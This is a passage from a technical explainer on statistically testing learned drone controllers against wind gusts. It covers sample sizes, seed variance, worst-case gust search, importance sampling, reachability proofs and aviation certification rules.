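flights. Telling 2% from 6% takes about 370 flights per controller, although the second controller crashes three times as often. Distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about as many, and *Physical AI* (2026) gives a figure of 356. The 50 flights in each cell of Huang's table would detect a difference between 2% and 6% less than a fifth of the time.

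Pairing can reduce this number too. If both controllers fly in the same gusts, only pairs in which one crashes and the other doesn't are informative. Six such pairs, all in favour of the same controller, are enough for significance, because that would happen by chance only $2/2^6$, or 3%, of the time. In the best case, where every gust that brings down the better controller also brings down the other, about 200 pairs are enough to tell a 2% crash rate from a 6% one.

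Engineers may also want to stop testing as soon as the result is clear. Checking an ordinary significance test after every flight and stopping at the first significant result produces too many false positives. Sequential tests correct for the repeated checks. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that they can reduce the number of robot trials by up to 70%, and that graded scores distinguish between policies faster than simple success or failure. For drones, the graded score could be tracking error, as long as it includes the crashed flights.

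### Flights from the same training run

These calculations assume independent flights. Flights of a single trained network can meet that assumption if their winds are drawn independently. But many studies make claims about a training method, such as "training in gusts improves robustness". For those claims, flights from the same training seed are not independent because they share one network, as in Huang's comparison.

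*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that robot-arm policies trained from different seeds behaved quite differently, and that some worked more reliably than others on the real robot. The team tested the policies in simulation with noise added to their actions and kept the best. This is a sensible way to choose a policy for use, but the chosen policy then needs to be tested again in new conditions.

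With $m$ seeds, $K$ winds for each seed and $N$ flights in each wind, the variance of the average result is, according to *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025),

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma_{seed}^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_{wind}^2}{mK}+\frac{\sigma_{flight}^2}{mKN}$$

Reducing the first term requires more seeds, because extra flights reduce only the later terms. Suppose four out of five training runs produce a policy that never crashes, and the fifth produces one that crashes half the time. The method's average crash rate is then 10%. The table shows how precisely different tests would measure that rate if the wind were sampled separately for each flight.

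| Policies | Flights per policy | Total flights | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 8.9 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 4.2 |

The formula for independent flights gives an uncertainty of 4.2 points for any 50 flights. With five policies, the true uncertainty is more than twice that, and making 100 times as many flights hardly reduces it.

A hierarchical bootstrap estimates this uncertainty without assuming a particular distribution. It resamples the seeds before the flights, as *How Much, Then Where* (2026) does with language-model agents. For two training methods, the steps are:

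1. For each method, draw as many seeds as there were originally. The draw is with replacement, so the same seed can appear more than once.
2. For each seed drawn, draw its flights in the same way.
3. Calculate the difference between the two methods.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

If the methods flew in the same winds, the bootstrap should resample matching flights together. With only three to five seeds, its interval is rough. If there are no crashes, the bootstrap fails completely, because every resample has a crash rate of zero. An exact binomial limit is better then. For example, if five separately trained policies all fly without crashing, the share of training runs that produce a crashing policy could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

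Using too few seeds can also make a statistically significant result impossible. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026) points out that five paired seeds can't reach the 5% level in a two-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, even if all five favour the same method. The smallest possible p-value is $2/2^5$, or 6.25%.

If every policy flies in the same set of gusts, the gusts are a second source of shared luck. Shulman had this structure in a study of whether models of a drone's motion look more accurate when their training data include parts of the test flights. The study trained networks from 20 seeds and tested them on 26 recorded flights. That gave 520 results, but only 20 independent seeds and 26 independent flights. With $I$ flights and $J$ seeds, the standard error is

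$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{rec}^2}{I}+\frac{\sigma_{seed}^2}{J}+\frac{\sigma_{\epsilon}^2}{IJ}}$$

where $\sigma_{rec}$ is the variation between recorded flights and $\sigma_\epsilon$ is the remaining variation. Including parts of the test flights reduced the apparent error by 12%, but the 95% interval just included zero. The safest approach is still to use separate wind records for training and testing, instead of different parts of the same one.

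### What a report should state

To judge a claim of robustness, a reader needs:

- the drone's mass, drag and thrust-to-weight ratio, and the controller's update rate and delay
- the training and test ranges for every disturbance, including the height, mean, intensity and gust length of the wind
- the severity at which each controller began to fail, or a statement that the tests never reached it
- whether all controllers flew in the same wind and sensor noise
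- how the team tuned each baseline, and what information each controller received
- the crash rule, and the number of crashes and flights with confidence limits
- the tracking error with crashed flights included, its median and tail, and the flight length and starting error
- motor saturation and control effort
- the number of training seeds, the results for each one, and how the team selected any policy it singled out

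## Finding the worst gust and estimating rare failures

If 3,000 random test flights produce no crash, the crash rate is probably below 0.1%, but even rarer failures can matter. Suppose a drone crashes about once in 31,600 flights, a probability of 3.2×10⁻⁵ per flight. A test of 3,000 flights would have no crashes 91% of the time, yet a fleet making 10,000 flights a day would lose a drone about every three days.

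Random tests are slow to find crashes because they don't favour the gusts most likely to cause one. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) explains that a failure may also need a particular sequence of disturbances, and that the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the flight. If a crash takes three strong gusts in a row and each has an independent 3% chance, the chance of all three is about 3 in 100,000.

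Engineers can search for a wind that causes a crash, estimate the crash rate by simulating dangerous winds more often than they occur and correcting for the difference, or prove that no wind within set limits causes a crash.

### Sweeping the gust length

The simplest search uses the 1-cosine gust, a single smooth hump of wind. The engineer fixes its peak, simulates a range of lengths and records the largest error for each.

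In the table below, the gust accelerates the drone by at most 1 m/s² and passes at 8 m/s. The first controller is the feedback controller from the earlier sections. The second adds an accumulated-sum term, which accelerates the drone back by 1 m/s² when the accumulated error equals a one-metre error lasting one second.

| Gust length | Duration | Largest error without the sum | Largest error with the sum |
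|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0.63 s | 5.6 cm | 5.6 cm |
| 20 m | 2.5 s | 16.5 cm | 15.7 cm |
| 45 m | 5.6 s | 22.0 cm | 18.7 cm |
| 100 m | 12.5 s | 24.3 cm | 15.5 cm |
| 200 m | 25 s | 24.8 cm | 10.4 cm |

Longer gusts are always worse without the sum, but with it the worst gust is about 45 metres long. An engineer who tested this controller only with gusts of 5 and 200 metres would record a largest error of 10.4 centimetres, little more than half the true maximum. Quantities that change faster than position, such as rotation rate, usually respond most to shorter gusts, so each quantity needs its own sweep of gust lengths.

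A single hump may not be the worst wind either. Suppose the push can change at any time but never exceeds 0.5 m/s² in either direction. The error can't exceed 12.5 centimetres without the sum, but it can reach 20 centimetres with it, about 60% more. This happens when the wind blows one way until the sum has built up to cancel it, then reverses, so that the wind and the sum briefly push the drone in the same direction.

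### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing searches over whole sequences of disturbances. The flight controller stays fixed while a reinforcement-learning algorithm controls the wind and earns reward for causing a failure.

Almost any drone will crash in a hurricane, so finding some failure is easy. Lee and colleagues therefore look for the likeliest one:

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_T}\;\sum_{t=0}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{such that the flight ends in failure}$$

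Here $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, $s_t$ is the state of the simulator and $p$ is the probability density of the disturbance. The method assumes that disturbances at different steps are independent, so the probability of a sequence is a product over steps. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the algorithm can collect one term as a reward at each step.

A Dryden simulator produces correlated successive gusts by filtering independent random numbers, so the search can choose those numbers instead of the gusts. Because the numbers follow a normal distribution, the most likely failure is the one whose numbers have the smallest sum of squares.

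According to *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), the search needs the simulator to do only four things: load a state, advance one step with a chosen disturbance, check whether the flight has ended, and check whether it has failed. The search can therefore test a neural network without access to its weights. In that paper, the controllers acted on images, and the search altered the images. Lee and colleagues also describe a version that chooses only the seeds of the random-number generator, for use with simulators that have hidden state.

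They tested prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was developing. They searched for the most likely near-collisions between two or three aircraft and reported them to the developers. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested software that predicts an aircraft's path, and found more failures, and more probable ones, than their baseline methods did.

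Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed but the older system, TCAS, did not. The same approach could find gusts that crash a learned controller but not a well-tuned classical one. That would reveal specific weaknesses even if the two controllers had the same crash rate. But a search that finds no failure doesn't prove that none exists.

### A worse gust than the designers expected

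In *Counter Optimization-Based Testing of Flight Envelope Protections in a Fly-By-Wire Control Law*, Braun, Steffensen and colleagues (2022) used a related search on a detailed simulation of a turboprop aircraft to find the largest load factor (lift divided by weight) that a pilot and a vertical gust could cause together. The flight controller was supposed to keep the load factor below 7.0, and the aircraft's ultimate limit was 10.5.

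The search used deep Q-learning, which trains a network to predict the total reward that will follow each available action. Every half second, the algorithm pushed, pulled or centred the pilot's stick and raised, lowered or kept the gust speed, which was limited to 10 m/s up or down. Nine choices at each of 16 steps give almost 2×10¹⁵ possible sequences. The reward was the largest load factor reached, minus penalties for flying too fast or ending in a state where the speed protections were active. Without these penalties, the search could have produced a dive that no pilot would fly.

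The controller's designers had guessed that the worst case was a dive, a sharp pull on the stick and an upward gust just as the load factor reached 7.0. That sequence produced a load factor of 9.3. After 1,587 simulated flights, the algorithm found a sequence that reached 9.6. This one also had a dive and a pull-up, but it added a downward gust at the start of the pull and then reversed the wind. Braun and colleagues believe that the first gust made the controller's integrators build up a correction, which then added to the second gust's effect. The reversing push in the earlier example works in the same way.

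The search improved on the designers' guess by only 3%, so their intuition was already good. It covered one starting condition and a few gust speeds, and Braun and colleagues warn that it may not have found the true worst case. It also ignored likelihood, so the result can't be used to estimate how often such a gust would occur.

The team's next paper, *Worst-Case Analysis of Complex Nonlinear Flight Control Designs Using Deep Q-Learning* (2023), is a stronger argument for the method because the search exposed a design error. The search found pilot manoeuvres that defeated the speed protection of a hovering electric aircraft. The engineers discovered that they had left an important coupling term out of the protection's design and revised the controller. The search used pilot inputs rather than gusts, but the same kind of search could test a learned controller in wind.

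### Estimating the probability of failure

A search can show that a failure is possible, but an engineer also needs to know how probable it is. The plain estimate is the share of simulated flights that crash. For a true failure probability $P$, its relative error after $N$ flights is typically

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-P}{NP}}$$

Suppose a drone crashes whenever a gust exceeds four standard deviations in one direction. If gusts are normally distributed, the crash probability $P$ is 3.2×10⁻⁵. Estimating it with a relative error of 10% takes about 3.2 million simulated flights, or three years of flight time at 30 seconds each.

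Importance sampling draws dangerous gusts more often and gives each one less weight. If $p(z)$ is the real probability density of a gust $z$ and $q(z)$ is the one the simulator draws from, the estimate is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\{\text{flight } i \text{ crashes}\}\,\frac{p(z_i)}{q(z_i)}$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is one for a crash and zero otherwise. A good choice for $q$ here is a normal distribution centred on the failure point, at four standard deviations. About half the simulated flights then crash, and each crash has a weight of

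$$\frac{p(z)}{q(z)} = e^{\,8-4z}$$

which is at most 0.00034. Averaged over all the flights, including the zeros, the weights come to 3.2×10⁻⁵. The number of flights needed for a 10% relative error is now

$$N = 100\left(\frac{e^{16}\,\Phi(-8)}{P^2}-1\right) \approx 450$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Those 450 flights take less than four hours of simulated time.

When a flight involves many gusts, it makes sense to search for the most likely failure first and then sample around it. At 30 updates a second, a ten-second flight uses 300 random numbers for each wind direction. Suppose the drone responds linearly and crashes at four standard deviations of position error. Shifting the random numbers towards the most likely failing sequence then requires only about 450 flights. Making the wind gustier instead, for example by raising the standard deviation of all 300 numbers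 by 20%, requires about 600 billion flights, far more than plain sampling. This is because the weight of each flight is the product of 300 ratios, so a few flights get enormous weights and most get almost none.

### What happens if the search misses a failure

Now suppose the drone carries a camera on one side and also crashes in gusts from the other direction, at only 3.5 standard deviations. The true failure probability is then 2.6×10⁻⁴. If the search found only the first failure, the simulator keeps drawing gusts centred on +4, and the chance that a given gust falls below −3.5 is about 3×10⁻¹⁴. The estimate stays at 3.2×10⁻⁵, about eight times too low. Its calculated error is still 10%, so the problem can't be detected from the results.

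Such a gust is very unlikely to occur, but if it did, it would have a weight of more than a billion and ruin the estimate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and notes that it can occur even when the new distribution produces many more failures. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) gives the formal condition that $q$ must be able to produce every failure. A normal distribution always satisfies this condition because it gives every gust some probability, but the example shows that this isn't enough in practice.

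If engineers know about both failures, they can draw half the gusts around each, and about 680 flights then give a 10% error for the total. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) adjusts a mixture of distributions automatically and reports accurate estimates for probabilities from 10⁻² down to 10⁻⁵. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) uses a neural network to transform the space of disturbances before searching for failures, and tests the method on problems including keeping an aircraft from hitting the ground.

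Another safeguard is to draw a tenth of the gusts from the ordinary wind distribution, so that no weight can exceed 10. But the simulator would still need about 43,000 flights on average to hit the missed failure once. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with an error guarantee for a finite number of samples, although such guarantees generally need a limit on the size of the weights.

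### Errors in the wind model

The 10% error accounts only for random sampling, and an error in the wind model can matter much more. If the real gusts have a standard deviation 10% higher than the model's, the crash threshold is only 3.6 real standard deviations from the mean, and the drone crashes more than four times as often as estimated.

The shape of the distribution matters even more. The patchy turbulence described earlier has the same overall standard deviation, but the drone with a single failure point would crash in it about 180 times as often as estimated (3.2×10⁻⁵).

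More realistic wind data don't automatically solve this. Huang generated all the large-eddy wind by rescaling one simulated record to different speeds, and acknowledges that the record may contain too few rare extremes. A ten-minute record can't show how strong the worst gust of the year will be. Search has the same weakness, because the most likely failure in the model may not be the most likely one outdoors.

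### Proving that no gust causes a crash

Reachability analysis doesn't need probabilities. It assumes that the wind stays within a set $W$ and calculates a region that contains every state the drone could reach:

$$X_{k+1} \supseteq \{\,f(x,\pi(x),w) : x\in X_k,\; w\in W\,\}$$

Here $X_k$ is the region at step $k$, $\pi$ is the learned controller and $f$ describes the drone's motion. Each step has three parts:

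1. Bound the commands that the network could give for any state in the current region.
2. Bound the motion that those commands and any permitted wind could produce.
3. Enclose the result in a simple shape and use it as the next region.

If no region touches an obstacle, then in the model no wind within the limits can cause a collision during the period analysed. The drone may still be safe if a region does touch an obstacle, because each region is usually larger than the set of states the drone can reach.

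The extra size comes partly from lost connections between variables. Suppose the position error lies between −0.1 and 0.1 metres, and the feedback controller's position term responds with an acceleration between −0.4 and 0.4 m/s², always towards the target. An analysis that keeps only these two ranges loses the connection between them, so it has to allow for a drone that is 0.1 metres off target and accelerating further away. Enclosing the true set in simple shapes also adds space. If a square region turns by 45° at each step and the analysis draws an upright square around it each time, the region is 32 times as wide after ten steps, although the true set hasn't grown.

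Better shapes reduce this growth. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) used zonotopes, symmetrical many-sided shapes that preserve many of the connections between variables. It followed a simulated glider with six state variables for 20 seconds, in steps of 0.01 seconds. The analysis showed that a network trained on adversarial examples would keep the glider within 2 units of its target path. For an ordinary network, the computed region extended beyond that limit, although the glider itself might not go that far.

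*Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) analysed a quadrotor controlled by a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, or about 1,400 parameters. The network is smaller than MonoRace's controller, and the vehicle model is much simpler than a real drone. The model has six state variables and linear equations of motion, and the network sets the tilt directly, so the analysis leaves out the rotation and motor lag that make a quadrotor hard to control. In both this benchmark and the glider one, the uncertainty was in the aircraft's state rather than the wind.

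Methods that handle larger models usually give weaker guarantees. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) modelled a quadrotor flying near an obstacle, using 13 state variables that included its full rotation. It trained a network to approximate the set of states from which a collision is avoidable, then separately checked how much of that set it could confirm as safe. The result shows where some controller could avoid the obstacle, but not whether a particular learned controller would.

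*PCA-DDReach* (2025) used simulated flights of a quadcopter with 12 state variables to construct a region around its path for 100 steps, or five seconds. The region has a confidence level of 99.99%, but the remaining 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving it is three times the failure probability in the gust example. Zhi, Wang and colleagues prove bounds on how much errors in the measured state can affect a controller's total reward in *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems Using Reward Martingales*.

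A proof also needs a limit on the wind, but Dryden turbulence has no maximum. If the limit is four standard deviations and the gusts take a new value every 1.25 seconds, the wind exceeds the limit in about one hour out of six. A higher limit makes this rarer but enlarges the regions. The analysis must also cover every sequence of gusts within the limit, however unlikely, including the carefully timed reversal that defeats an accumulated sum.

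### What aviation rules require

The European rules for large aeroplanes already include a search for the worst gust. As Huang notes, section 341 of the certification standard CS-25 uses both 1-cosine gusts and continuous von Kármán turbulence. Engineers must try enough gusts between about 18 and 214 metres long to find the worst response for each structural load. Doubling a gust's length raises its peak speed by 12%. The turbulence has a length scale of 762 metres, and a stretch of air that long would take 95 seconds to pass a drone hovering in an 8 m/s wind. The rule tests whether the structure can withstand the loads, not how accurately a controller tracks the aircraft's path.

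CS-25 doesn't apply to small drones. In the EU, drones under 25 kilograms can fly without individual authorisation if they stay low, within sight of the pilot and away from crowds. Riskier flights generally need an authorisation based on a risk assessment. In the US, drones under 25 kilograms can fly under Part 107 without an airworthiness certificate. None of these rules require a gust search like the one in CS-25.

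Rules for machine learning in aviation are still in draft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. It covers AI that assists people or works with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal was due in 2026. It will adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

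A drone that flies itself seems closer to EASA's Level 3 (advanced automation), which the first proposal doesn't cover. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper that includes Level 3 and reinforcement learning, with comments due by 12 August. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists robustness testing among the evidence it expects and suggests asking whether the evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions". Searches for the worst gust could supply some of those edge cases, though the paper doesn't prescribe a method.

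The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for aircraft systems that use machine learning. In August 2025, SAE/EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish it in June 2026, but in late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. A separate report on how the standard applies to reinforcement learning, and what it lacks, is due by 30 June 2027, so guidance for controllers trained with PPO may take longer than guidance for other networks.

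The US FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes AI that stays fixed in service from AI that keeps learning. Most of the controllers described here stay fixed in flight, but the one Konatala and colleagues tested on a business jet keeps learning. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, the FAA warns that continued learning could make a system less safe than it was originally.

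*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US report from June 2026, recommends new standards and certification processes for AI. It also examines run-time assurance, in which a monitor tracks the aircraft during flight and can switch to a simpler, trusted controller when the learned one approaches a safety limit.
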